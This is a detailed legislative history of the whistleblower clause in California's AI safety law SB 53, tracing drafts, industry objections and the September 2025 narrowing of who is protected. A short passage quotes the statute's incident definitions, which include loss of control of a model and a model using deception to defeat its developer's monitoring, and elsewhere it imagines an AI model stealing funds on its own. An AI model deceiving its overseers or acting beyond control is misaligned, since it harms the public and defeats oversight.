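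The spring drafts of SB 53 already went further than the experts on several of these points. They covered some contractors and advisors, and they set numerical thresholds for the harm that counted as a critical risk. They also protected reports of dangers that broke no law, and this protection predated the experts' first draft, so it cannot have come from the expert report. The California Legislature's *SB 53* later states that the group "recommended sound principles", which is accurate, though those principles were not a draft of the whistleblower clause.

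The experts were firmer about how to choose which companies a law should cover. They warned against relying on computing power alone and wrote that monetary cost is difficult to compare across developers. This advice raised a problem for the March version of SB 53, which used the cost of computing power as its only test of which companies to cover.

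## The July 2025 rewrite: wider protection and industry objections

On July 8, 2025, three weeks after the expert report came out, Wiener replaced SB 53 with a much longer text. At a hearing on July 16, he said he had been waiting for the report, had found "very solid policy recommendations" in it and had written them into the bill (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025).

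The new text made SB 53 a transparency law that would require the largest AI developers to publish how they manage the worst risks. The bill set no safety standard and did not forbid the release of a dangerous model. The whistleblower clause remained, in its own chapter of the Labor Code, and now covered workers who reported breaches of the new duties.

### New duties, new violations

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) summarized the July 8 text for the hearing. A large developer would have to:

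- write, implement and publish a safety and security protocol, covering how it tests for catastrophic risk, reduces that risk and guards its models against theft
- publish a transparency report, with the results of its risk assessments, when it releases a new model
- publish its assessments of the risks from using its models internally
- tell the Attorney General within 15 days about any critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model or a loss of control that injures someone
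- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages it

The whistleblower clause protected workers with reasonable cause to believe that the company had broken any of these rules or that its activities posed a catastrophic risk.

The July text would have better protected an engineer whose managers skip a weapons test that the company's protocol promises. Under the spring draft, she could have reported only the false promise, but the July text would have let her report the skipped test itself, because it required the company to "implement" its protocol as well as publish it. It would therefore have made it illegal for large developers to engage in the kind of conduct that the governor's experts had cited as dangerous but lawful.

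Committee staff left some doubt about this by writing that the bill "simply requires developers to explain" how they handle catastrophic risks. But the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, told the hearing that companies would define their own protocols and publish them, "and then they will have to follow them". The word "implement" supports her reading.

Once these duties were state law, Section 1102.5 would also protect ordinary employees who reported a breach of them. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* makes a similar point about the enacted law, under which a company breaks California law if it fails to meet its duties. The new ground for reporting therefore mattered most to people whom Section 1102.5 does not clearly cover, such as independent contractors.

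The engineer with the chemical-weapon results would still have to rely on the clause's other ground, reporting a catastrophic risk. If her company had followed its protocol and published its reasons for releasing the model, it might have broken no rule.

Staff also credited Wiener's recent amendments with adding protection for reports of falsehoods in a developer's protocol or transparency reports. The March draft already protected reports of false or misleading statements about managing critical risk, so this protection was only partly new. The July text was narrower in one respect, because a false statement now had to be materially false to break the law.

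### How much danger, and at which companies

The July rewrite replaced "critical risk" with "catastrophic risk" throughout the bill. The thresholds for casualties and damage stayed the same at first, but the developer's activities now needed only to "materially contribute" to the harm. Those activities included using a model as well as developing, storing or deploying it, so an employee could report a danger from a model that the company used internally and never released.

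The harm also had to involve a "dangerous capability". For weapons, this meant the model could give "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing them. The engineer's employer could now argue that the help her tests had found was useful but not expert-level. She would need only reasonable cause to believe that it was expert-level, but the spring draft had not required even that.

The committee's amendments, in the July 17 version, cut the threshold for deaths or serious injuries from 100 to 50. Staff explained most of the major amendments at length but gave no reason for this one. The lower threshold widened the whistleblower clause. An engineer who feared that a model would help someone seriously injure 80 people would be covered under the new threshold but not the earlier one.

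Another amendment narrowed the definition of a large developer. The July 8 text defined one as a developer that had trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The committee added a requirement that the developer also have annual revenue of more than $100 million, to spare small startups the cost of compliance. Staff took the revenue figure from a transparency proposal by Anthropic.

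The whistleblower chapter used the same definition, so workers at companies that did not meet it also lost protection from retaliation. A young company can raise billions and train a very large model before it earns much revenue. Exempting it from writing reports may be reasonable, but it could easily comply with a ban on punishing whistleblowers. Staff did not discuss a wider definition for that chapter.

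From 2027, the Attorney General could also redefine "large developer" by regulation, and so change which workers had protection. The regulation could cover only well-resourced companies at the frontier of AI development.

### Who counted as an employee

The committee's July text fixed the March draft's definition of "employee," which had used undefined terms from SB 1047 and seemed to describe contractors as firms.

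An employee was now "a person who performs services for an employer". The definition expressly included corporate officers, and contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisors "involved with assessing, managing, or addressing catastrophic risk". It then named four kinds of people in this second group:

- independent contractors
- freelance workers
- people employed by a labor contractor, meaning a business that supplies workers to do a client's usual work
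- board members

A self-employed chemist who tested models for pay now had a clear claim to protection. So did a tester who worked inside an AI company but was paid by a staffing agency. A director who gave the Attorney General the company's quarterly report of employees' concerns would also have been protected, if her work for the board involved catastrophic risk.

Ordinary employees did not have to work on risk to be protected. An accountant, for example, would be protected if she reported evidence that her company had hidden a failed safety test. A contractor who did not work on risk probably would not be, because the drafters would have had no reason to specify risk work for contractors if every contractor qualified.

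Like the earlier versions, the definition did not mention former employees.

### Contracts and outside testing firms

The March draft banned any "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevented a protected report. The July text added contracts to that list, so the ban clearly covered individual nondisclosure agreements. The July text also banned large developers from entering into any contract that prevented reports protected by Section 1102.5, which protects employees who report fraud or any other breach of law.

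The ban on contracts that blocked reports about catastrophic risk or the new transparency duties covered agreements people had already signed, because a developer could not "enforce" them. The ban for Section 1102.5 covered only entering into a contract, so it would not affect older agreements.

Neither ban dealt with public criticism or vested equity, the main issues in the OpenAI dispute.

A separate rule covered outside firms that provided goods or services related to catastrophic risk. A large developer could not use a contract or policy to stop such a firm or its employees from reporting to the Attorney General, a federal authority or the developer itself. The grounds for reporting were the same as for the developer's own employees. The new transparency reports would also have to describe any limits the developer placed on what outside testers could disclose about their assessments.

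However, this rule banned silencing but did not mention retaliation. A developer could not forbid a testing firm from contacting the Attorney General, but it could perhaps retaliate by giving the next contract to another firm. The testing firm could also dismiss an employee who contacted the Attorney General, because the rule bound only large developers. SB 1047's final version had bound testing firms too.

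| Element | March 27 version | July text with the committee's amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Who must obey | Developers that used at least $100 million of computing power to train a model | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue above $100 million |
| Danger to people | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries |
| Violations workers may report | False or misleading statements about managing critical risk | Any breach of the transparency duties |
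| Silencing | No rule, regulation or policy that prevents a report | The same, plus contracts |
| Reports to a supervisor | Only if the supervisor could investigate, discover or correct the problem | Any person with authority over the employee |
| Outside testing firms | No separate rule | No contract or policy that stops them from reporting |

### Some of the widening was probably older

Some of the changes in the right-hand column may predate July. In its letter about the July bill, the California Chamber of Commerce quoted the definition of employee as covering people "involved with assessing, managing, or addressing critical risk". The March text referred to critical harm and the July text to catastrophic risk, so the Chamber was probably quoting the only version between them, the Senate Appropriations Committee's draft of May 23.

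The California Legislature's (2025) September staff analysis for the Assembly floor debate also supports this conclusion. Its summary of the whistleblower clause is out of date: it includes the ban on contracts that silence whistleblowers and the protection for reports to a supervisor, but still uses the term "critical risk". Staff most likely copied the summary from an analysis of the May draft.

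If so, legislators had already extended the ban to contracts, protected reports to supervisors and fixed the wording on contractors more than three weeks before the final expert report. That report could not have caused those changes, although the experts' March draft might have influenced them. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* is consistent with this timing. It described the original protections as remaining in the July bill and now covering violations of the new transparency rules. By Wiener's account, those rules did come from the expert report.

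The dates also matter for how closely legislators examined the clause. Staff of the Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee did not assess its merits. They wrote that the Assembly Judiciary Committee had responsibility for the whistleblower provisions and had "thoroughly analyzed" them. But the Assembly Judiciary Committee (2025) had put the bill on its agenda for July 1, so it voted before the new text appeared on July 8. It approved the bill 12 to 0, and LegiScan records no committee amendments with that vote.

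### What would happen to a report

SB 1047 would have let officials publish individual complaints. The July 16 amendments to SB 53 instead required the Attorney General to publish a yearly summary, starting in 2027, that combined workers' reports and left out names. The Attorney General could also pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. The reports themselves would be exempt from California's public records law.

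The committee added fines for breaches of the transparency duties. They ranged from $10,000 for an unknowing violation that put nobody in danger to $10 million for a repeated, knowing violation that created a material risk of death or catastrophe. A worker who reported a breach could therefore expose her company to a large fine.

These fines did not apply to retaliation, because the ban on retaliation was in a different chapter. Staff noted that New York's RAISE Act, a similar bill then awaiting its governor's decision, set a $10,000 penalty for each violation of its whistleblower rules. In California, workers would mainly have to sue for themselves. Assembly Appropriations staff later found that SB 53 left unclear who would enforce its whistleblower protections, according to the California Legislature's September analysis.

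### The Chamber's fear of abuse

The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups wrote to the committee with the position "oppose unless amended". Ronak Daylami, the Chamber's representative, told the hearing that the Chamber had taken no position on the earlier version. The coalition's long letter, which the committee printed, is mostly about the new transparency duties, with two paragraphs on whistleblowers.

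In the first, the coalition argued that the clause needed more protection against abuse, which could harm a developer's trade secrets, intellectual property and reputation. It thought that limiting the clause to officers and people involved in critical risk helped, but that it still covered too many people. The clause might include anyone who tested models or worked on trust and safety, which deals with product misuse, not only "those working at the highest level of assessment". The coalition gave no example of abuse and proposed no specific safeguard, writing that it was still exploring several.

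The coalition misread the clause, which had no such limit for ordinary employees. The definition began with anyone who performs services for an employer, then used the word "including" to add officers and some outsiders. The phrase about risk work applied only to the outsiders. The mistake is understandable, because most of the definition's wording is about contractors and officers. But the clause covered more people than the coalition described, so the coalition had more reason to worry about the number.

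Its objection about trade secrets was weaker. The clause protected reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to the press or rival companies. The exemption from the public records law further reduced the risk of a leak, and the Attorney General had to keep trade secrets out of the yearly summary. Some risk remained because a report could pass through several government offices, and more readers would make a leak more likely.

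Abuse by employees is a more serious concern. An employee who expects to be fired for poor work could first report a supposed catastrophe and then claim retaliation. If she showed that her report had contributed to the dismissal, the company would then bear the heavy burden of proof, as in the March draft. The new duties made this easier to attempt, because a late transparency report was also a violation, and one much easier to find than a catastrophic risk.

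The clause had some safeguards against this. An employee needed reasonable cause for her report, and a temporary court order could not stop the company from disciplining or dismissing her for unrelated conduct. An employer with good records of her poor work should usually win, though the case might be expensive.

Limiting protection to senior assessors would also have excluded many of the people most likely to find a problem. The engineer with the chemical-weapon results is a tester, and her managers might learn of the danger only from her.

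The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group that opposed the bill, argued that the definition of catastrophic risk left room for "subjective interpretation by whistleblowers or regulators". Its letter is unreliable on the July text because it also objected to a $100 million computing-cost threshold that Wiener had already removed. But predicting whether a model will contribute to 50 deaths does take judgment, and competent engineers could disagree. The reasonable-cause standard protects an engineer who has good grounds for her view, so a company can face a claim over a danger that its other experts consider remote.

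### Calling contractors "employees"

The coalition's second objection was that the definition of "employee" should not include "non-employees like contractors", because this created "unnecessary risks of misclassification later". Misclassification means treating a worker as an independent contractor when the law makes her an employee, with rights such as overtime pay. The coalition did not explain the risk, but it presumably feared that a contractor in a later pay dispute would cite SB 53 as evidence that the state already considered her an employee.

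The bill limited this risk by applying its definition only "for purposes of this chapter", which was about whistleblowers. A court would have little reason to use it in an overtime case. Still, calling a freelancer an employee could cause confusion, so companies had some reason to want a different word.

The coalition suggested that the bill could "achieve the same stated end" by protecting a "covered person", a category that would include both employees and contractors. Contractors would have lost nothing from this change if the rest of the clause had stayed the same. In this letter, the coalition objected to the label but did not ask legislators to leave contractors unprotected. Legislators removed contractors from the clause in September, but this letter is not evidence that the Chamber asked them to.

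### The sponsors' reply

The sponsors' letter, from Secure AI Project and a coalition of advocacy groups, did not answer either objection. They defended the clause by writing that the expert report had recommended stronger whistleblower protections, which overstated the report's advice that policymakers "may consider" them. The sponsors added that SB 53 followed this advice by protecting reports of catastrophic risks and of violations of the bill.

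They responded to concerns about the burden on companies by arguing that the bill applied only to the largest developers and required little beyond what these companies already did voluntarily. That reasonably answers complaints about paperwork, but it does not address false claims of retaliation or the legal status of contractors.

The hearing did not settle these questions either. Daylami and Robert Boykin, of the trade group TechNet, testified about the focus on developers' size, the disclosure duties and the proposed audits, but neither mentioned whistleblowers. Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur who supported the bill, said only that its reporting requirements and whistleblower protections would provide needed information. Bauer-Kahan stressed that existing law protected only reports of illegal conduct. She told the opponents she knew they "weren't opposed" to the whistleblower protections,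 because these had been in the earlier bill. Nobody corrected her, although Daylami had just told her that the Chamber had taken no position on the earlier bill, and the committee's own analysis included the coalition's objections.

The committee approved the bill 10 to 0 (Assembly Committee on Appropriations, 2025). Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) gave the vote as 9 to 0, probably because the committee kept the roll open for absent members after the first count.

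Jacqui Irwin, a member who had not voted for SB 1047, voted yes but urged Wiener to settle his differences with the opponents and make sure the governor could accept the bill. Wiener said that talks with the industry and Newsom's administration had begun and would speed up. At that point, the bill still counted contractors as employees.

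## The September 2025 narrowing

The Assembly Appropriations Committee released SB 53 from its suspense file on August 29 with amendments, which appeared in the September 2 text. On September 5, the Assembly rewrote the bill on the floor. LegiScan lists no later amendments, so the September 5 text became law.

The July version of the whistleblower clause would have protected every employee of a large AI developer, along with many outsiders who worked on catastrophic risk. The enacted clause protects only employees with certain jobs.

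### Two rewrites in four days

The September 2 text removed the independent audits that large developers would have needed from 2030. The California Legislature's floor analysis of that text gives the revenue threshold for a large developer as $500 million, up from $100 million in July. The whistleblower chapter used the same definition, so workers at companies with revenue between those figures lost protection. Staff still described "whistleblower protections for employees and contractors of large developers", so contractors remained covered.

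Staff then updated the analysis for the September 5 text, and the matching sentence in the new version mentions only "employees of frontier model developers" (California Legislature). The official digest also changed on September 5, replacing "an employee" with "a covered employee, as defined" (California Legislature). The removal of contractors and the new limit on which employees are covered therefore both date from the floor amendments.

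| Element | July 17 text | Enacted law | Date of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | All | Only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | September 5 |
| Contractors, freelancers, agency workers and unpaid advisors | Those involved with catastrophic risk | Removed | September 5 |
| Board members | Those involved with catastrophic risk | Removed, unless they are also covered employees | September 5 |
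| Danger a worker may report | A catastrophic risk | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk | Probably September 5 |
| Companies that may not retaliate | Those with a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $100 million | Those with a model above 10²⁶ operations, whatever their revenue | September 2 (threshold raised to $500 million) and September 5 (revenue test dropped) |
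| Companies that must run an anonymous process | Those with a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $100 million | Those with a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | September 2 |
| Risks from publicly available information | Included | Excluded | By September 5 |
| Theft of a model as a critical safety incident | Included | Only if it causes death or injury | By September 5 |

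One of these changes helped workers by extending the ban on retaliation. The September 5 version applied it to every "frontier developer", meaning any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The July text did not cover a young company with a very large model and little revenue, but the enacted law does.

### Contractors, advisors and directors

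The July definition of an employee included anyone who performs services for an employer, corporate officers, and several kinds of outsiders whose work involved catastrophic risk. The enacted definition has no such list. It covers "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", according to the California Legislature's analysis for the September 11 committee hearing.

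Staff explained in that analysis that, as a result, third parties "such as red-teamers or auditors" no longer had protection. (Red-teamers are testers who try to provoke dangerous behavior from a model.) A July rule had stopped developers from silencing outside testing firms. Staff mentioned no exception for that rule, so it seems to have been removed too.

Staff described the change as removing contractors, but it also affected board members and unpaid advisors. They are not usually employees, and were protected in July only because the definition named them. Officers are better placed because most are employees, though a head of safety would probably still qualify and a chief financial officer probably would not. An agency worker might argue that the AI company is legally her employer as well as the agency, but the definition no longer names her.

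### Where "covered employee" came from

SB 1047 used the phrase "assessing, managing, or addressing" to determine which contractors and unpaid advisors had protection, and SB 53 did the same until September. Until then, ordinary employees did not have to meet that test. On September 5, the drafters removed contractors and advisors from the clause and applied a version of the test to employees.

They also made the requirement stricter. Outsiders previously had to be "involved with" the work, but a covered employee must now be "responsible for" it. Someone who spends an afternoon helping a colleague with a safety test is involved with assessing risk, but her employer could deny that she is responsible for it. The engineer with the chemical-weapon results has a good claim to protection, because testing models for danger is her job. The July version would have protected the accountant who finds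 evidence that her company hid a failed safety test, but the enacted clause does not.

The new term also limited which colleagues could receive a report. Workers may still go to the Attorney General, a federal authority or anyone with authority over them. They may also tell a colleague who can investigate, discover or correct the problem, but that colleague must now be a covered employee too. A company lawyer who investigates complaints might not qualify if her job does not involve safety incidents.

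### A second test for danger

Until September, the bill required an employee who reported a danger to have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities posed a catastrophic risk. The enacted clause requires reasonable cause to believe that those activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk.

The phrase most likely entered on September 5. It appears in the digest of that day's text, and the California Chamber of Commerce's coalition objected to it in a letter about that text, after not mentioning it in July. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the privacy committee, said at the September 11 hearing that she believed this protection had been in the bill "since the beginning" (CalMatters). The bill had protected reports of danger from the beginning, but the March draft required only a critical risk.

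SB 53's phrase "specific and substantial danger" almost certainly comes from the federal Whistleblower Protection Act, which refers to a "substantial and specific danger". Charlie Bullock and Mackenzie Arnold had suggested the federal test to the governor's experts in April, but the experts left it out of their report, so it must have reached the bill some other way.

The federal phrase is the whole test in its own statute, which sets no minimum number of deaths. SB 53 adds the phrase to a definition that already requires a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so a worker must satisfy both tests. "Specific" probably excludes a general fear that powerful models are unsafe. "Substantial" may add little, since a risk of more than 50 deaths is substantial on most readings.

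The reference to health and safety could narrow protection more. A theft of $2 billion by an AI model acting on its own could meet the definition of catastrophic risk without endangering anyone's health. A worker who foresaw such a theft might not be protected for reporting it unless the company had also broken one of its transparency duties.

### Narrower definitions

The thresholds for deaths and damage did not change in September, but the definition of catastrophic risk narrowed in other ways. It now excludes risks from information publicly accessible in a substantially similar form. SB 1047 had a similar exclusion, which the early drafts of SB 53 had dropped. The engineer's employer could again argue that the chemistry was in textbooks. But the source must be something "other than a foundation model", so the company could not defend itself by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives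 the same answers.

Two more exclusions cover lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm. A fall in the value of equity also no longer counts toward the $1 billion. Without that rule, a minor failure might have qualified as a catastrophe if news of it reduced a company's market value by $1 billion.

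The cyberattack part of the definition is much narrower than in the March draft, which could cover any cyberattack that did enough harm. The enacted text (California Legislature) requires the model to carry out the attack "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Wiener told the September 11 hearing that he worried about models that "make it easier to shut down the banking system or the electric grid". Such an attack may fall outside the definition if criminals direct the model at every step.

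The definition of a critical safety incident changed as well. Four kinds of event now qualify:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to defeat its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

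In July, this definition mainly determined which events a company had to report to the state. Since September 5, it has also determined which employees are protected, because a covered employee must be responsible for the risk of these incidents. A company could argue that a security engineer who guards a model's weights works only to prevent theft, and that theft alone is no longer an incident. The engineer could answer that a stolen model might well lead to deaths, so preventing theft is part of managing the risk of an incident.

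The clause uses these incidents to define whose job qualifies for protection. A worker in such a job can report a danger that has not yet harmed anyone. The San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit news organization that investigated the amendments, misread the incidents as a list of what workers may report and concluded that protection usually begins only after someone has been hurt.

It is less clear whether workers may report dangers from smaller models. Committee staff listed the exclusion of models below the computing threshold among the September changes, but Wiener told the hearing that whistleblower protections were an exception and "do apply to smaller models as well". He was probably right, because the definitions that refer only to frontier models apply to the transparency chapter, and the whistleblower clause is in the Labor Code. The digest also describes the clause as protecting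 people "working with foundation models", a category with no minimum size.

### What survived

A frontier developer still may not make or enforce a rule, regulation, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. But the ban now protects only covered employees, so a nondisclosure agreement that stops a freelance tester from contacting the Attorney General no longer breaches it.

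The anonymous internal process also remained, though only large frontier developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) must provide one. A covered employee needs a good-faith belief to use it, and the company must update the employee monthly on its investigation. The September 5 text widened the grounds for using the process. According to the digest, workers could previously report a catastrophic risk or false statements about managing that risk, and they can now report any violation of the act. However, the new danger test also applies to the internal process.

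Covered employees also kept their right to be notified of the protections, and a worker who wins in court can still recover her lawyer's fees. The burden of proof did not change either, and it remains heavy for the company once she shows that her report contributed to her punishment. None of the 13 changes that staff listed as made since July concerned notice, fees or the burden of proof.

The other ground for a report, a breach of the transparency duties, became broader in one way and narrower in another. By September 2, the text required large developers to "comply with" their safety protocols as well as implement them. This removed most of the doubt about whether a company that skips a promised test breaks the law. But the September amendments excused false statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances, which left workers with fewer false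 statements to report.

Workers at smaller frontier developers have less to report under this ground. Their companies need to publish only basic facts about a new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. They must also report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. They do not have to write a safety protocol, so an employee who sees a careless release may have to rely on the danger test.

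The Attorney General must still publish a yearly summary of workers' reports with names removed, and the reports themselves remain exempt from the public records law. Officials who pass a report to another part of government must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security.

### What the industry had asked for

Committee staff wrote that legislators had narrowed the bill in September "to address opposition concerns", and they listed the removal of contractors among the changes. This is the best official evidence of motive, but it does not identify which opponent wanted which change. The California Legislature's updated floor analysis repeats the list without giving any reason.

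In the Chamber coalition's letter of July 12, some of those opponents made two complaints about the whistleblower clause. The final text includes changes that resemble what they wanted on both points.

One objection was that the clause covered too many people. The coalition had wrongly believed that it was already limited to people doing risk work. The September 5 text added that limit and narrowed it from people "involved with" such work to those "responsible for" it. This was close to what the coalition wanted, though its letter had not proposed the new wording.

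The coalition's other complaint was about calling contractors "employees". It suggested the term "covered person" for a category that would include both employees and contractors. Legislators adopted the word "covered" but left contractors out. If they were responding to this letter, they gave the coalition more than it had asked for in writing. The coalition may have asked for more in private, or someone else may have. The shared word is weak evidence that the letter influenced legislators, because "covered" is common in American statutes.

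The danger test is harder to trace to the industry. The Chamber of Progress had complained that the definition of catastrophic risk left room for "subjective interpretation", and someone may have added the federal phrase in response. If so, it did not satisfy the Chamber coalition, which called the new terms "inherently subjective" in a September letter and asked for a clear threshold. The coalition also cited the Sarbanes-Oxley Act as a federal law that protects reports of substantial and specific dangers, but that act is mainly about corporate fraud, and the phrase comes from the Whistleblower Protection Act.

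In its September letter, the coalition still objected to the clause as a whole. It argued that existing law already covered AI safety and that SB 53 "rewrites California's already robust whistleblower protections for just one industry". As evidence, it cited a Labor Code section on unsafe working conditions, which would not help an engineer worried about people outside her workplace. The coalition thanked Wiener for his recent amendments in general but did not mention the removal of contractors.

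Industry arguments may have contributed to the change that helped workers. Opponents had complained since July that the bill singled out companies by size and ignored small developers with dangerous models. On September 5, legislators extended the retaliation ban to frontier developers of any size and gave the smaller ones some transparency duties. This was consistent with the Chamber coalition's complaint, although the coalition wanted the bill to go further in that direction.

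### What the people involved said

Wiener said at the September 11 hearing that he had "worked intensively with stakeholders including the administration" before accepting the floor amendments. Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, said the amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and stakeholders, and that they addressed "good faith concerns about large developers". These statements show that Newsom's office took part in the talks that produced the September 5 text, but neither man said what it had asked for or whether it had discussed whistleblowers.

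Billen also said the amendments brought the bill closer to the expert report's recommendations, but that does not explain the new limit on which employees are covered. The experts had left open whether to cover contractors but had not suggested excluding any employees. The legislature's findings in the enacted law nevertheless include their description of whistleblower protections as "key instruments to increase transparency."

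Sunny Gandhi, also of Encode, gave the most direct account of pressure from companies, telling the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had urged Wiener's team to consider the harm from protecting insiders who might reveal proprietary information. If too many people had protection, he said, the number who might use it unfairly "goes really high". He described the result as a balance between protecting the public and protecting trade secrets.

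Gandhi's statement deserves weight because his organization sponsored the bill and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the industry's influence over it. It supports the view that companies wanted fewer people protected and that their preference affected the final text. But he did not name any companies or say who wrote the definition of a covered employee.

Wiener has not provided the details. Soon after the bill passed, he told the Public Press that he could not recall them. When the newspaper asked his office which organizations and people had been involved, a spokesperson said the office was "unable to answer these questions". The Senate Rules Committee released letters that companies and groups had sent to other committees, but it disclosed no communications with Wiener or his staff. It cited an exemption that allowed but did not require it to withhold such records.

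Wiener's staff acknowledged talks with TechNet, a trade group whose members include AI companies, and said Anthropic had provided "technical assistance", which could mean anything from correcting a definition to proposing new language. Politico had reported in July that Wiener wrote to several AI companies asking for feedback and suggestions, so he had invited some of this contact.

Anthropic publicly supported the final bill. In its letter, the company praised "clear whistleblower protections" for reports of violations and of "substantial dangers to public health/safety from catastrophic risk". The second phrase paraphrases the new danger test, so Anthropic was almost certainly writing about the September 5 text. The letter shows that the company accepted the narrower clause, but not that it asked for the change, since it might equally have supported the July version.

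OpenAI and Meta took no formal position, and neither is on the September 11 lists of supporters and opponents. Diane Dixon, the committee's vice chair, asked Wiener why the large platforms had not taken a position, and reminded him that he had met with them. He answered, "I can't speak for them."

A company can stay off these lists and still lobby through a trade group or in private meetings. The Public Press cited a Rolling Stone report that "the company" had worked to weaken SB 53, but the preceding sentence mentioned both the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, so it is unclear which company the Public Press meant. This is not enough evidence to attribute any particular change to OpenAI. No comparable report connects Meta with the whistleblower clause.

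The evidence that opponents' concerns led to the changes is strongest for the removal of contractors and the limit on which employees are protected. Committee staff said that legislators had narrowed the bill to meet those concerns, and a sponsor described companies' worries about how many people would be protected. The evidence is weaker for the new exclusions from catastrophic risk. Staff attributed them to opponents' concerns, but no one has publicly explained who proposed them. The evidence is weakest for the danger test, where the record shows only that a federal phrase two lawyers had recommended in April appeared in the bill in September.

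### What legislators knew when they voted

The floor amendments sent SB 53 back to the privacy committee, where Bauer-Kahan allowed each side two witnesses, with two minutes each. The business groups referred members to their letters, and no one mentioned that contractors had lost protection. Bauer-Kahan praised the whistleblower clause for allowing "individuals in these companies" to come forward, but did not mention that most of them no longer qualified.

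Committee staff again relied on the Assembly Judiciary Committee's review of the whistleblower provisions. But the Judiciary Committee had voted two months before the term "covered employee" entered the bill, and the bill did not return to that committee. Staff defined the term in their September 11 analysis and explained that outside testers had lost protection. But their list of 13 changes mentioned only contractors, so a member who read just the list would not have learned that most ordinary employees had lost protection too.

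Senators had even less information about the change. The California Legislature's analysis for the return vote used the term "covered employee" without defining it and did not mention the removal of contractors. Staff also wrote that the bill created "enhanced whistleblower protections", which was true compared with existing law but did not indicate that the clause had just become narrower.

The privacy committee approved the bill 12 to 1 on September 11. The Assembly passed it the next day by 59 to 7, with 14 members not voting. The Senate's analysis gives the Assembly count as 45 to 7, but staff wrote it before the roll call was available, and members probably added votes later. On September 13, the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes by 29 to 8, with three members not voting. In May, the Senate had passed the much shorter whistleblower and CalCompute bill with no votes against.

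While the bill awaited Newsom's decision, Wiener's office published a collection of endorsements, *What They Are Saying*, in which it said the bill protected "employees who reveal evidence of critical risk or violations of the act". "Critical risk" was the term from the spring drafts, and the office did not mention that only some employees qualified.

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. It became Chapter 138 of that year's statutes. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) described the law as an expansion. It did expand on the protections in Section 1102.5, because some employees could now report a danger that broke no law without risking their jobs.

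## What the narrowing changed for workers, and the dispute over it

SB 53's whistleblower clause took effect on January 1, 2026. How much a worker lost in the September rewrite depends on her job and on what she has to report. The losses are easier to see if we follow the same four people through four texts: SB 1047 as the legislature sent it to Newsom, the March 2025 version of SB 53, the July 2025 version, and the enacted law.

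### Four people, two reports

Suppose a company has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, spent over $100 million on the computing power, and earns more than $500 million a year. All four texts would bind it. Four people there have good grounds for a report to California's Attorney General:

- a **risk evaluator**, an employee who tests models for danger
- a **product engineer**, an employee who builds features for customers and sees the test results in a shared folder
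- a **freelance tester**, whom the company pays to check its models for weapons knowledge
- a **board member**, who sits on the board's safety committee and is not an employee

The first report is about a dangerous model, which gives expert-level help, unavailable elsewhere, with a chemical weapon that could kill more than 100 people. The company has kept all its promises and made no false statements, and SB 53 allows it to release the model.

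The second report is about the company's false announcement that an outside laboratory checked its weapons tests. The tests were sound and the model is fairly harmless, so the announcement is the only thing to report.

In the table, "yes" means that the whistleblower clause itself protects the report.

| Person | Report | SB 1047, final version | SB 53, March 2025 | SB 53, July 2025 | Enacted law |
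|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk evaluator | Danger | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk evaluator | False statement | Perhaps, under Section 1102.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Product engineer | Danger | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Product engineer | False statement | Perhaps, under Section 1102.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes, under Section 1102.5 |
| Freelance tester | Danger | Probably | Probably | Yes | No |
| Freelance tester | False statement | No | Probably | Yes | No |
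| Board member | Danger | No | No | Yes | No |
| Board member | False statement | No | No | Yes | No |

The evaluator lost little from the narrowing, because she could report the danger under every version, and the enacted law protects her better than SB 1047 would have if she reports the false statement. *SB 1047* would have let workers tell the state about dangerous models and breaches of the bill's safety duties. It would also have banned false statements about a company's safety protocol, but only where they broke another state law. To report the statement under Section 1102.5, she would have needed reasonable cause to believe that it was, for example, unfair competition. Otherwise she would have had only the company's anonymous reporting process.

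The product engineer lost her protection for reporting the danger. Section 1102.5 does not protect that report either, because the release breaks no law. She can still report the false statement, because SB 53 made it illegal for a frontier developer to mislead the public about catastrophic risk. The California Legislature expressly preserved the right of other employees to report violations of the new law under Section 1102.5. Under that section, she may report to any government agency, which is a wider choice of recipients than the new clause gives the evaluator.

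The freelance tester had full protection in July and none in September. Before July, it was unclear whether she was covered, despite the earlier bills' apparent aims. SB 1047 took its definition of a contractor from a Labor Code section on public works, and that definition, like the March draft's, described a firm. The July text was the first to name freelancers.

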